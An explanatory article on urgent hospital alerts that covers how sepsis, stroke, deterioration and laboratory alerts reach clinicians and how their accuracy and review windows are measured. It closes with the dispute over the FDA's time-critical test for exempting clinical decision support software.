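# Urgent clinical alerts: how time pressure and alert thresholds limit human review

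## How a clinical alert works and how its accuracy is measured

A clinical alert is a message that hospital software sends to staff when a patient's data point to a danger that needs prompt attention. It is a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations for care decisions. Hospitals use urgent alerts because warning signs often appear in a patient's record before anyone acts on them. Abnormal heart rate, breathing, blood pressure or consciousness can appear several hours before a cardiac arrest, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a death, according to *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review of randomized trials.

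Before an alert can lead to treatment, a clinician has to notice it, check whether it is right and decide what to do. This takes time that the patient may not have. How long the check takes and how many other alerts need the same clinician's attention depend a good deal on how the tool works and how often it is wrong.

Tools that send urgent alerts include deterioration and sepsis scores, stroke software and critical laboratory flags. Deterioration and sepsis scores combine vital signs, laboratory results and other record entries into a number that represents the patient's risk. (Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail.) Who receives these alerts varies by hospital. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis tool in San Diego that alerts nurses,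 one at Duke University whose dashboard rapid response nurses watch, and a surgical intensive care unit where nurses could use the alert to page doctors, pharmacists and the charge nurse to the bedside. Stroke software examines a brain scan for signs such as a blocked artery and messages the stroke team, which usually includes a neurologist, a radiologist and the specialist who removes clots. Critical laboratory flags are the simplest of the three. The laboratory's computer compares a result, such as a potassium level, with a fixed limit, and laboratory staff typically phone the ward nurse or the clinician who ordered the test.

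### From measurement to treatment

In early 2026 the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia ran a new tool, P-WIN, in its intensive care unit for 90 days without showing staff the alerts. The tool predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest or the unplanned insertion of a breathing tube. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes each step up to the point where a message would have gone out.

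A clinical alert starts with a measurement, such as a blood pressure recorded by a nurse or a result filed by the laboratory. P-WIN collected 550 variables from the electronic record every 30 minutes, mostly medications, laboratory values and bedside observations. Any such tool depends on what staff have already entered. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people who receive, review or build alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The doctors who review requests for new alerts pointed out that staff often enter vital signs after the fact, which uses up some of the time for acting before the software calculates anything.

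The software turns the data into a score or applies a rule. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) is a study of a hospital where the old sepsis alert fired whenever a patient had at least two signs of whole-body inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction. P-WIN instead estimates the risk over periods from one to 12 hours, using six statistical models that its developers fitted to past patients' records.

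The tool then compares the patient's score or measured value with the alert threshold, the level at which it notifies someone. The Philadelphia team had set its threshold in advance, at a level that caught 80% of emergencies in older records. A score above the threshold does not always produce an alert, because the tool may hold back repeats. After each alert, P-WIN sent no more alerts about the same child for 12 hours.

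P-WIN stopped there, since nothing reached a clinician. Henry and colleagues give figures for the remaining steps from TREWS, the machine-learning system that replaced the old sepsis alert. TREWS produced 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Someone has to see an alert and acknowledge it, which may take only a click. Checking it takes more work, because the clinician opens the record, looks for another explanation and, if possible, goes to see the patient. The doctors and nurses whom Henry and colleagues interviewed considered seeing the patient very important, and one emergency doctor said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see." Then the clinician decides. Staff entered a judgment within an hour for 53% of the alerts and within three hours for 73%, and 11% never received one. These times measure only when staff recorded a decision, not how long or how carefully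 they checked.

Treatment begins only after all this, and it takes more time because a doctor must order an antibiotic, the pharmacy must supply it and a nurse must set up the infusion. In their worked example for sepsis, Rolnick and Weissman allow half an hour for the response (*Early Warning Systems*, 2019).

### How the alert arrives, and what it claims

An interruptive alert is a pop-up that the user must act on or acknowledge before continuing other work. A passive display puts the score on a dashboard, in a patient list or in a flag on the chart, and clinicians look at it when they choose to.

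*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a randomized trial in outpatient clinics, compared a pop-up alert with a passive one. Clinicians who got the pop-up decided to screen the patient at 18 times the rate of those who got the passive version. Screening for suicide risk in a clinic is very different from responding to a collapsing patient on a ward, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Pop-ups would probably still get more responses than passive alerts, since people easily miss what they do not have to look at.

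The response may be very quick, though. Khan and Schnipper cite a large academic health system where pop-ups appeared to inpatient staff 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of their work, or roughly five seconds each. The count covers pop-ups of every kind, but five seconds is long enough to close a window and far too short to check a patient for sepsis. Doctors in the Boston interviews accepted a hard stop for serious dangers and wanted something milder for the rest. *Alert to Action* describes a similar approach at the Ochsner health system in Louisiana, where a sepsis tool sorted patients into four bands of risk and triggered pop-ups only for the top two. The aim was to limit alert fatigue, the decline in attention and response that follows exposure to many alerts, especially false ones.

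Detection tools recognize a condition that is already present, while prediction tools estimate the risk of an event within a set period, such as the next 6, 12 or 24 hours. Stroke software and laboratory flags are detection tools, deterioration scores are mostly prediction tools, and sepsis tools can be either.

An alert that predicts an emergency gives clinicians more time than one that reports an existing problem, but less evidence to check. A radiologist can check a reported clot by opening the scan. P-WIN's earliest alert within the day before an emergency came a median of about 15 hours ahead, when the child may look no different from other patients on the ward. TREWS's developers ran into this problem and, after feedback from clinicians, made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, giving up some warning time so that doctors would have something to verify.

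### Counting right and wrong alerts

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Both describe how the tool performs on patients whose true state is already known. A clinician responding to an alert does not know whether the patient has the condition, and so needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct or the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

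Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients and 100 of them have the condition. Its tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and it sends one alert for each patient it flags.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| Total | 270 | 1,730 | 2,000 |

The tool finds 80 of the 100 sick patients and misses 20. It also flags 10% of the 1,900 others, producing 190 false alerts. Of the 270 alerts, 80 are correct, so the PPV is about 30%. Staff therefore check between three and four flagged patients, on average, for each one who has the condition.

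Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) argue in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* that early warning tools should be judged by a different standard from ordinary diagnostic tests, where a PPV of 30% would look very poor. At a PPV of 50%, staff examine two patients for each deterioration the tool correctly predicts, which may be acceptable when a missed patient could die. The argument assumes that a brief assessment is enough to confirm or dismiss the alert. If each check takes a doctor twenty minutes, the same PPV means far more work.

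### Why rare conditions produce mostly false alerts

The tool in the example has not malfunctioned. Its 10% error rate applies to 1,900 people and its 80% success rate applies to only 100. The general formula makes the role of prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, explicit:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

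With the numbers above, that is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 0.30. With the same tool and 2,000 patients, changing only the number who are sick gives very different results.

| Patients with the condition | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (20%) | 320 | 160 | 67% |
| 100 (5%) | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| 40 (2%) | 32 | 196 | 14% |
| 10 (0.5%) | 8 | 199 | 4% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes across the last three rows, while the number of true alerts falls almost to zero. Hospital wards have low rates of deterioration, like those toward the bottom of the table. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the rate among general ward patients at about 0.02 per patient-day, or two events a day for every 100 patients. At that rate, even a tool with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV of only about two thirds, and lowering the specificity to 96% would cut the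 PPV to one third.

They also describe an 18-year-old student whose blood donation repeatedly tested positive for HIV. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, but only about one in 5,000 women like her carried the virus at the time. Given the positive test, her chance of having the virus was around 4%.

Real tools score the same patient repeatedly, which complicates measuring their accuracy. In Philadelphia, about 5% of admissions included an emergency that counted in the analysis, and P-WIN caught 73% of the emergencies. Its PPV was 0.12 when counted by admission, meaning that roughly one flagged child in eight went on to have an emergency that the tool had caught in time. When counted by alert, the PPV was 0.04, or one alert in 25. Part of the gap comes from repeated alerts on the same child. Tweedy and colleagues also counted an alert as true only if the emergency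 followed one to 24 hours later, so a warning two days ahead counted as false. Both figures are accurate, but the per-alert figure describes what the nurse who answers each alert experiences.

In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues likewise argue that a sepsis model's PPV per patient can make it look better than it will seem to staff who receive its alerts hour after hour. They ran a model on the records of 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. At a sensitivity of 80%, it would have produced 0.55 alarms an hour for each patient who did not have sepsis. A four-hour pause after each alarm reduced this to 0.14 an hour, still more than three a day per patient.

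### What the area under the curve leaves out

The main result reported in studies of new models is usually another number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, also known as the C-statistic. To draw the curve, researchers plot the sensitivity at every possible threshold against the share of patients without the condition whom the tool would wrongly flag. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An area of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that they do no better than chance.

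This comparison takes one patient from each group, however large the groups are. In the 2,000-patient hospital, the area under the curve would be the same whether 400 patients had the condition or ten, while the PPV would fall from 67% to 4%. Do and colleagues chose the area because they wanted to compare a model across hospitals where sepsis was more or less common. It was 0.84 on the American records that the model was developed from and 0.67 in Berlin, which showed that the model performed worse there. But a hospital that has to staff the response also needs to know how many alerts to expect, and the area under the curve does not provide that number.

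Choosing the tool with the larger area under the curve can even mean choosing the wrong one. Romero-Brufau and colleagues showed this with two imaginary scores. The first had an area of 0.93 and caught 85% of deteriorations, but it produced 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients, and only one alert in nine was correct. The second had an area of 0.88 and caught 70%, with six alerts a day, of which about one in three was correct. A hospital with plenty of staff might still prefer the first score because it misses fewer patients, but the areas alone do not show this trade-off. The area also averages over thresholds that no hospital would use, because they would flag far too many healthy patients.

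The PPV doesn't account for when an alert fires. Rolnick and Weissman imagine several sepsis tools, each with alerts that are correct half the time. One fires, on average, an hour before anyone could have recognized the sepsis from the available data. Another fires more than a day after that point, when doctors have already found and treated all the patients it correctly flags. These late alerts still count as true positives, and a clinician has to stop and check them.

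## What makes a clinical decision time-critical

A clinical decision is time-critical when waiting to make it reduces the good that treatment can do. (The US Food and Drug Administration uses the same term, with legal consequences, for decision support software.) The time left for checking an alert, once the other steps from measurement to treatment have taken their share, is the review window:

Review window = time in which treatment still gives its benefit − (detection + notification + reaching the patient + starting treatment)

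Detection lasts from the start of the illness until the software flags it. Notification lasts from then until a person sees the message, and then someone has to get to the bedside. Starting treatment lasts from the order to the first dose or the start of a procedure. Shortening any of these delays, for example by keeping antibiotics on the ward instead of in a distant pharmacy, gives staff more time to check. If the delays add up to more than the time available, there is no review window, and treatment would come late even if the clinician accepted the alert without reading it.

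The formula assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. In practice, a neurologist can read a scan while nurses prepare the procedure room, so a check that overlaps with preparation may add no delay.

### Danger, urgency and interruption

A patient can be in grave danger without needing a decision that day. For example, some software estimates the risk that a patient will die within 90 days. A patient with a high score may have advanced cancer or a failing heart, and the score may prompt a doctor to ask what care the patient wants. That conversation is important, but the doctor can have it tomorrow or next week, after reading the record and talking with the family. Interrupting the doctor with a pop-up during another task would not help the patient.

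A score that predicts deterioration within 24 hours is harder to classify. The emergency could come in one hour, in twenty-three, or never. Someone has to decide soon whether to examine the patient, which is a much smaller decision than whether to treat. A nurse who sees a moderately raised score at 2 p.m. can usually finish giving another patient's medicines first, but should not leave it until the next morning's round. A very high score, or a patient who already looks ill, would justify an interruption. Many of P-WIN's alerts left plenty of time, but a nurse who receives an alert cannot tell whether it is one of them.

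A potassium result of 7 mmol/L is time-critical because at that level the heart can go into a fatal rhythm with little warning. The upper limit of normal is about 5. A doctor has to decide within minutes whether to treat, so the laboratory should interrupt someone to report the result. The doctor also has to consider quickly whether the result is wrong, because blood cells that break in the sample tube release potassium.

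A hospital that ranked its alerts only by risk of death might put the 90-day score near the top, even though clinicians have by far the most time to review it.

### The cost of delay in stroke

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery that supplies the brain. If the artery is large, a specialist can often pull the clot out through a thin tube, usually passed up from the groin, in a procedure called thrombectomy. The best-known evidence on timing comes from HERMES, a collaboration that pooled individual records from 1,287 patients in five randomized trials. After 90 days, 46.0% of the thrombectomy patients could live independently, compared with 26.5% of those given only medical treatment, according to *Revolution in acute ischaemic stroke care*, a guide to the procedure.

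In *Time to treatment with endovascular thrombectomy and outcomes from ischemic stroke*, Saver, Goyal and colleagues (2016) used the HERMES data to study how long this benefit lasts. It remained statistically detectable up to 7 hours and 18 minutes after the first symptoms, according to *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions*. Among 390 patients in whom doctors had restored most of the blood flow, each hour of delay lowered the odds of a less disabled outcome by 16%.

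Suppose a patient's symptoms begin at 8 a.m. and the patient reaches the hospital by ambulance at noon. Before adopting alert software, four stroke centers in Houston took a median of 100 minutes from the hospital door to the groin puncture. At that pace, the procedure starts at 1:40 p.m. The HERMES limit is 3:18 p.m., which leaves 98 minutes for review beyond any checking the doctors already do during the first 100. If the same patient arrives at 1:30 p.m. instead, eight minutes are left.

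The 98-minute limit marks the point where a benefit was no longer detectable in the trials, but the patient loses some of that benefit well before then. Saver and colleagues, quoted in MDedge, estimated that for every 1,000 patients with successful thrombectomy, restoring blood flow 15 minutes sooner after arrival would leave 39 less disabled, including 25 more who could live independently. If the effect is proportional over shorter times, a five-minute check that delays the procedure would leave about 13 in every 1,000 more disabled. That harm matters, but the risk to each patient is small, and doctors may reasonably accept it to avoid operating on someone who has no clot.

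The limit also varies between patients, because some people's brain tissue survives much longer on a reduced blood supply. The DAWN trial enrolled patients 6 to 24 hours after their symptoms began if their scans suggested they still had tissue to save. Of those who had thrombectomy, 49% became independent, compared with 13% of the others. DEFUSE 3 used a similar method up to 16 hours, and the corresponding figures were 45% and 17%. Both trials left out patients who had already lost too much tissue by the time of the scan, so the results do not show that delay is harmless.

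Delay also seems to matter somewhat less in everyday hospital records than in the pooled trials. *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy* describes patients who did better with earlier treatment, but the differences were modest once the researchers adjusted for stroke severity and the site of the blockage. Stroke still has the clearest evidence that an hour matters, because the HERMES trials assigned patients to treatment at random. They did not randomize the delay, so the hourly estimate depends on comparing patients who arrived or were treated at different times.

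### Severe potassium disturbance

Doctors don't have figures for potassium as precise as those from HERMES, so the case for treating it quickly rests mainly on physiology and on experience with patients whose hearts stopped. Potassium controls the electrical activity of heart muscle. When potassium is too high, intravenous calcium can steady that activity within minutes, while insulin given with glucose takes longer to move potassium from the blood into cells. Very low potassium can also cause dangerous rhythms, but doctors have to replace it carefully because infusing it too fast can stop the heart.

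Doctors have no reliable estimate of how long they can safely review a potassium result of 7 before treating the patient. Deliberately delaying treatment to measure deaths would be unethical, and comparing patients who happened to wait would be misleading because doctors treat those with the most alarming heart tracings first. One patient may have a cardiac arrest ten minutes after the laboratory calls, while another with long-standing kidney disease may tolerate the same level for hours. Some of the available time has also passed before the result arrives, because it describes the blood when the sample was drawn. A heart tracing takes only a few minutes and can show that treatment should not wait for a second blood test, but a normal tracing does not rule out danger.

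### The cost of delay in sepsis

The evidence on antibiotic timing comes mostly from observational studies, which compare patients treated sooner with those treated later. One of the largest, *Time to treatment and mortality during mandated emergency care for sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017), examined 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York after the state began requiring hospitals in 2013 to use protocols for recognizing and treating sepsis. Each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in the hospital. The time taken to give a first large dose of intravenous fluid showed no such association.

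The 4% is an increase in the odds of death. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a 4% increase in mortality for each hour, which a reader could take to mean four more deaths per 100 patients. In New York, 22.8% of the patients died. Raising the odds by 4% from there gives 23.5%, or about seven more deaths per 1,000 patients. That is a lot of deaths across a state, but it is a small change in one patient's risk and much less than the harm from an hour's delay in stroke.

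Seymour and colleagues acknowledged that the patients treated later might have differed in ways the data did not show. They calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the link between a slower start to the required care and death only if it was at least twice as common among these patients and raised the odds of death by more than 35%. They also did not know whether the antibiotics suited the infection.

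Hospitals have firmer time limits than this evidence might suggest. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international guideline group, recommends antibiotics, ideally within an hour of recognition, for patients with septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure caused by sepsis) and for those with probable or definite sepsis without shock. When sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it suggests a rapid investigation, then antibiotics within three hours of the first suspicion if doctors are still concerned about infection. The panel rated the evidence for all these limits as very low certainty.

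These limits can be used to calculate a review window for an emergency patient. *The Association Between Antibiotic Delay Intervals and Hospital Mortality Among Patients Treated* (2021) covers 24,093 visits for suspected sepsis at 12 hospitals in the southeastern United States, where the median time from ordering an antibiotic to starting the infusion was 0.6 hours (36 minutes). The table is based on the assumptions that the time limit starts with the alert and that someone needs 15 minutes to see it and reach the patient.

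| | Possible sepsis, no shock | Septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for antibiotics | 180 min | 60 min |
| Seeing the alert and reaching the patient (assumed) | 15 min | 15 min |
| From order to infusion | 36 min | 36 min |
| Left for review | 129 min | 9 min |

Two hours is enough for blood tests, a chest X-ray and a second opinion, while nine minutes allows a quick examination and a look at the record. At the 12 hospitals, a quarter of patients waited 1.2 hours or more between the order and the infusion, so that delay alone would exceed the one-hour limit. Staff may move faster for a patient in shock, so nine minutes is probably a pessimistic estimate. The guideline's clock starts only when someone suspects or recognizes sepsis, so the calculation also leaves out the time before detection, when the infection may already have been getting worse for hours.

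### The dispute over sepsis without shock

Few doctors would argue for delaying treatment when a patient is in septic shock. Doctors disagree about how urgently to treat the larger group with sepsis or suspected sepsis but no shock, for whom the benefit of treatment an hour sooner may be very small. Even in the New York data, each hour of delay in completing the required tests and antibiotics was associated with a 2% increase in the odds of death among patients who did not need drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 5% among those who did.

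Pak, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality*, tested how much the estimated link between antibiotic delay and death depends on the method of analysis. Using the records of 104,248 adults with suspected infection at five hospitals, they progressively adjusted for more differences between patients, excluded very long delays, separated septic shock from sepsis without shock, and allowed the effect of each hour to vary. These changes altered the size of the estimated effect and sometimes its direction. In the most fully adjusted analysis of patients treated within six hours, each hour of delay was associated with 7% higher odds of death in septic shock. For sepsis without shock the estimate was 3%, with a margin of error that included no effect.

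Assuming that every hour of delay adds the same risk can hide a period when delay does no harm. Suppose mortality is 10% for anyone treated in the first six hours, then rises by one percentage point an hour until the twelfth. If patients are spread evenly across the 12 hours, a straight line fitted to them rises by half a point every hour, including the first six. When Pak and colleagues examined each hour separately, they found a similar pattern in patients without septic shock, for whom only delays of more than six hours were associated with higher mortality. In septic shock, every hour of delay was associated with higher mortality. At the 12 southeastern hospitals, too, the time from triage to the antibiotic order had no statistically significant effect on deaths until it passed six hours.

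Differences between patients can bias these studies in either direction. In 24 Norwegian emergency departments, 13.6% of patients who got antibiotics within an hour of admission died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those who got them after two to three hours, according to *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment*. Doctors most likely recognized and treated the sickest patients first, which makes delay look safer than it is. Delay can also look more dangerous than it is when patients have vague symptoms. Doctors take longer to suspect infection in these patients, and if they are also frailer or more seriously ill, some of their deaths will be wrongly attributed to delay.

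Conlon, Seelye and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of vague symptoms in *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*. Trained staff read the notes of 29,647 patients at 67 Michigan hospitals and recorded their symptoms. Patients with stomach or bowel symptoms were less likely to get antibiotics on time, and those who reported fever were more likely to. After the researchers allowed for these differences, patients without low blood pressure still had lower adjusted 30-day mortality if they were treated on time (15.2%) than if they waited longer (17.3%).

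This is good evidence that confounding doesn't explain everything, but weaker evidence about the effect of a single hour's delay. For these patients, "timely" meant within five hours of arrival. The median wait was 2.4 hours in the timely group and 7.8 hours in the delayed group. A harm that begins at around six hours, as Pak and colleagues found, could produce much of the same difference. The Michigan patients also all had sepsis, which staff confirmed from the records afterward, whereas a doctor responding to an alert does not yet know whether the patient has it.

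The case for treating early also draws on patients whose sepsis is only suspected. The Hospitalist's *Does the time to first antibiotics affect the risk of progression* reports that 7.4% of more than 74,000 such patients at the University of Kansas Hospital developed septic shock. Relias Media's *Delaying Antibiotics in Patients with Suspected Infection Increases Risk of Septic Shock* reports that the risk rose by 4% with each hour that antibiotics were delayed. This study was also observational, but it gives doctors a reason to keep watching patients whose treatment they hold back.

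Treating every flagged patient immediately can also cause harm. If doctors gave antibiotics after every alert from a tool with a PPV of 30%, seven of every ten patients they treated would not have the condition. Unnecessary antibiotics can damage the kidneys, cause allergic reactions and lead to *Clostridioides difficile*, a serious bowel infection, and they promote antibiotic resistance, as *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients suffering from infections* describes. A doctor who stops at "possible sepsis" may also overlook the heart failure or blood clot that is making the patient ill.

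For a patient with possible sepsis but no shock, the evidence favors using the available time for a proper check, but not leaving the alert unreviewed for six hours. A randomized comparison would give a better answer. *Assessment of implementation methods in sepsis* describes a plan for one at 18 emergency departments, comparing treatment started within one hour with treatment started within three.

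### How lead time widens the window

An alert can give clinicians more time by arriving before they would have noticed the problem themselves. Lead time can be measured from the alert to the event it predicts, as with P-WIN's 15 hours, or from the alert to when clinicians recognize the problem on their own. Measuring to the event usually makes a tool look more useful. If a nurse was already worried about a child ten hours before a cardiac arrest, an alert 15 hours before the arrest gave clinicians five extra hours.

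At the 12 southeastern hospitals, doctors took a median of 2.7 hours after triage to order antibiotics. Suppose an alert arrives one hour after triage for a patient whose doctor would otherwise have taken 2.7 hours. The alert then comes 102 minutes before the doctor would have placed the order. If seeing the alert and checking the patient take 20 minutes, the order goes out 82 minutes sooner than it would have without the software. If they take the whole 102 minutes, the patient is no better or worse off than without the alert.

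If the alert arrives three hours after triage, the doctor has already ordered the antibiotic, and no lead time is left for review. A late alert can still help if the order got lost, but it cannot speed up a decision the doctor has already made.

When researchers measure an alert's lead time against a definition of sepsis, they can miss that doctors already suspected it. Dutta and colleagues found that a sepsis model's alerts came a median of 3.4 hours before onset under their main definition. But the model's inputs included information that doctors and nurses had entered during care. When the researchers kept only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is a concern, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent skill may have come from patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

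Stroke software detects strokes rather than predicting them, so it can only shorten the wait between the scan and a specialist's review. Those minutes may still matter more than an hour's warning of sepsis. With that warning, the patient in the example above would get antibiotics about two hours after triage instead of more than three. That could matter a great deal in septic shock, but Pak and colleagues' results suggest that it would make little difference to survival in patients without shock.

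## Whether an urgent alert can be independently reviewed in the eyes of the law

In the United States, the time a clinician has to check an alert helps determine whether the software behind it is legally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which legally include software that helps diagnose or treat disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software if clinicians can check its recommendations for themselves. The FDA argues that clinicians are unlikely to have time for this in an emergency, so it treats software that issues urgent alerts as a device.

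### The four criteria for exemption

Software has to meet all four of these criteria to be exempt:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
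4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how the agency interprets each criterion. Stroke software that reads brain scans fails criterion 1 no matter how much time the doctor has, and the FDA has special rules for the kind that alerts a stroke team. Software that calculates a potassium level from an analyzer's signal also fails this criterion. But once the result is in the patient's record, it counts as medical information, which other software can use without losing the exemption.

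Vital signs are harder to classify. The FDA counts hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, but generally does not count routine measurements from separate clinical encounters. A deterioration score that uses nurses' checks every four hours falls between these two cases.

Under criterion 3, the FDA expects software to offer options rather than a specific diagnosis or instruction. Since January 2026, it has applied enforcement discretion when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

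Independent review means that a clinician checks the basis of a recommendation well enough to make their own judgment. To make this possible, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians what the software is for, what information it uses, and how it was built and tested. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

A tool can fail criterion 4 even when the doctor has enough time to review its advice. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a routine mammogram. The doctor can consider the suggestion without time pressure, but the software still fails because the doctor cannot see what information it took from the record or which variables most influenced its advice.

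### How the FDA moved the time test

The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions under criterion 3, although that part of the law contains nothing about time. McCarty (2022) reported in *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent* that Bradley Thompson, a regulatory attorney, immediately attacked the addition.

Thompson is also general counsel of the Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Coalition, an industry group that petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. According to MedTech Dive, the group wanted the FDA to clarify that supporting a time-critical decision would not automatically make software a device. Some companies welcomed the guidance, including Bayesian Health, a maker of sepsis detection software, which said the clarity was helpful. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that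 Senator Bill Cassidy sided with the critics in 2024.

The FDA rejected the petition in January 2025. According to Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025), the agency argued that its interpretation followed the plain language of the statute. On January 6, 2026, it issued revised guidance that moved the time test from criterion 3 to criterion 4. In National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), attorneys at Polsinelli noted that one reference to time remained under criterion 3 and suggested that it was an oversight. The FDA deleted the leftover wording when it reissued the guidance on January 29.

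The law firm Covington considers the FDA's overall approach to time-critical software unchanged. But moving the time test to criterion 4 matters for some developers because of the new enforcement discretion policy. A tool that gives a single risk score may fail criterion 3, but the FDA can now overlook that failure. It does not overlook a failure of criterion 4. If a deterioration score uses no images or continuous signals and its basis is well explained, the time test could be the only reason the FDA still regulates it.

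### The FDA's argument and the objections to it

The FDA argues that urgent decisions do not leave enough time to review a recommendation. Urgency also makes people rely more on automated advice. A clinician will therefore rely primarily on the software, which criterion 4 does not allow.

A clinician can do much of the review before there is a patient to treat, by learning a tool's purpose, inputs and test results during training. Only the details about the individual patient have to wait for the alert. If those details are a potassium result and a drug order, the check may take seconds. But P-WIN, the Philadelphia tool, collects 550 variables, and nobody could retrace its calculation at the bedside, even with several hours to do it.

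The FDA recommends putting the most important information first and avoiding information overload, which should also shorten the user's review. The CDS Coalition wanted the exemption to depend on transparency alone. It argues that if users can see enough to reach their own conclusions, any errors they make are a matter for state medical boards (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). But transparency helps only if the user has time to read the explanation.

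Urgent decisions vary widely in how much time they leave for review. In the earlier sepsis calculation, the review window was nine minutes for septic shock and 129 minutes for possible sepsis without shock. The FDA says that a clinician is "unlikely" to have sufficient time, yet it excludes all software intended for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision." Elsewhere in the guidance, it describes urgency as one consideration in applying criterion 4, which sounds less absolute.

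*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley's commentary on the January 6 version, objects that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their practice. They do, but a physician who can treat a collapsing patient quickly may not be able to check software quickly at the same time. The objection is more persuasive for decisions that allow an hour or two.

The FDA's claim about reliance is that urgent situations increase automation bias because users do not have enough time to consider other information. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. The FDA's only citation is a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings, which Cooley complains predates the widespread use of smartphones. The paper's age doesn't make it wrong, but one aerospace paper is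 weak support for a rule about hospitals, especially since researchers have run experiments with clinicians. The claim also depends on the one before it. If urgency increases the bias by leaving too little time, it should have less effect on a doctor who has two hours to check.

Clinicians with very little time may still not rely primarily on the software, because some ignore it. Many of the five-second responses to pop-ups described earlier were probably dismissals, and someone who closes an alert unread has neither reviewed it independently nor relied on it. Other clinicians treat the alert as a reason to see the patient, then decide based on what they find. The FDA's conclusion is most convincing when the software recommends a treatment and the clinician can't quickly check at the bedside whether the recommendation is right.

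Thompson's main objection is legal: according to BioWorld, he argued that the time test was "extra-statutory," meaning that the FDA had added a condition Congress did not write. He later told Al-Faruque that the agency was "legally wrong." None of the four criteria mentions time, which supports his objection, but the objection was stronger when the test came under criterion 3. Criterion 4 requires software to be intended to enable independent review, and it is hard to see how software can enable a review that nobody has time to carry out. That reasoning supports regulating an alarm for septic shock, but it is a weaker basis for regulating every tool that someone might describe as urgent.

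The guidance is not legally binding, so a company can follow its own reading of the statute if it is willing to defend that reading. Thompson said the petition would help such companies show they were acting in good faith.

### Testing the boundary on the FDA's examples

The FDA has not said how many minutes or hours make a decision time-critical. Covington lists this among the questions that the 2026 guidance did not answer, and the Polsinelli attorneys warn that the term could cover many areas of health care. Developers have to work out which decisions count from examples such as these.

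| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Detects sepsis or stroke from patient information and sounds an alarm | Device |
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | No enforcement if it meets the other criteria |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin | Exempt if it meets criterion 4 |
| Assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote | Device |
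| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | No enforcement if it meets the other criteria |
| Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Device |

A sepsis or stroke alarm fails both criterion 3 and criterion 4 because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports time-critical decisions. The FDA does not distinguish between an alarm for septic shock and one for possible sepsis in a stable patient, even though clinicians have far more time to review the second.

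The cardiovascular score shows the effect of the time rule most clearly. Both versions use the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain. They differ only in how far ahead they predict, and shortening that period to 24 hours is enough to bring the software under FDA oversight.

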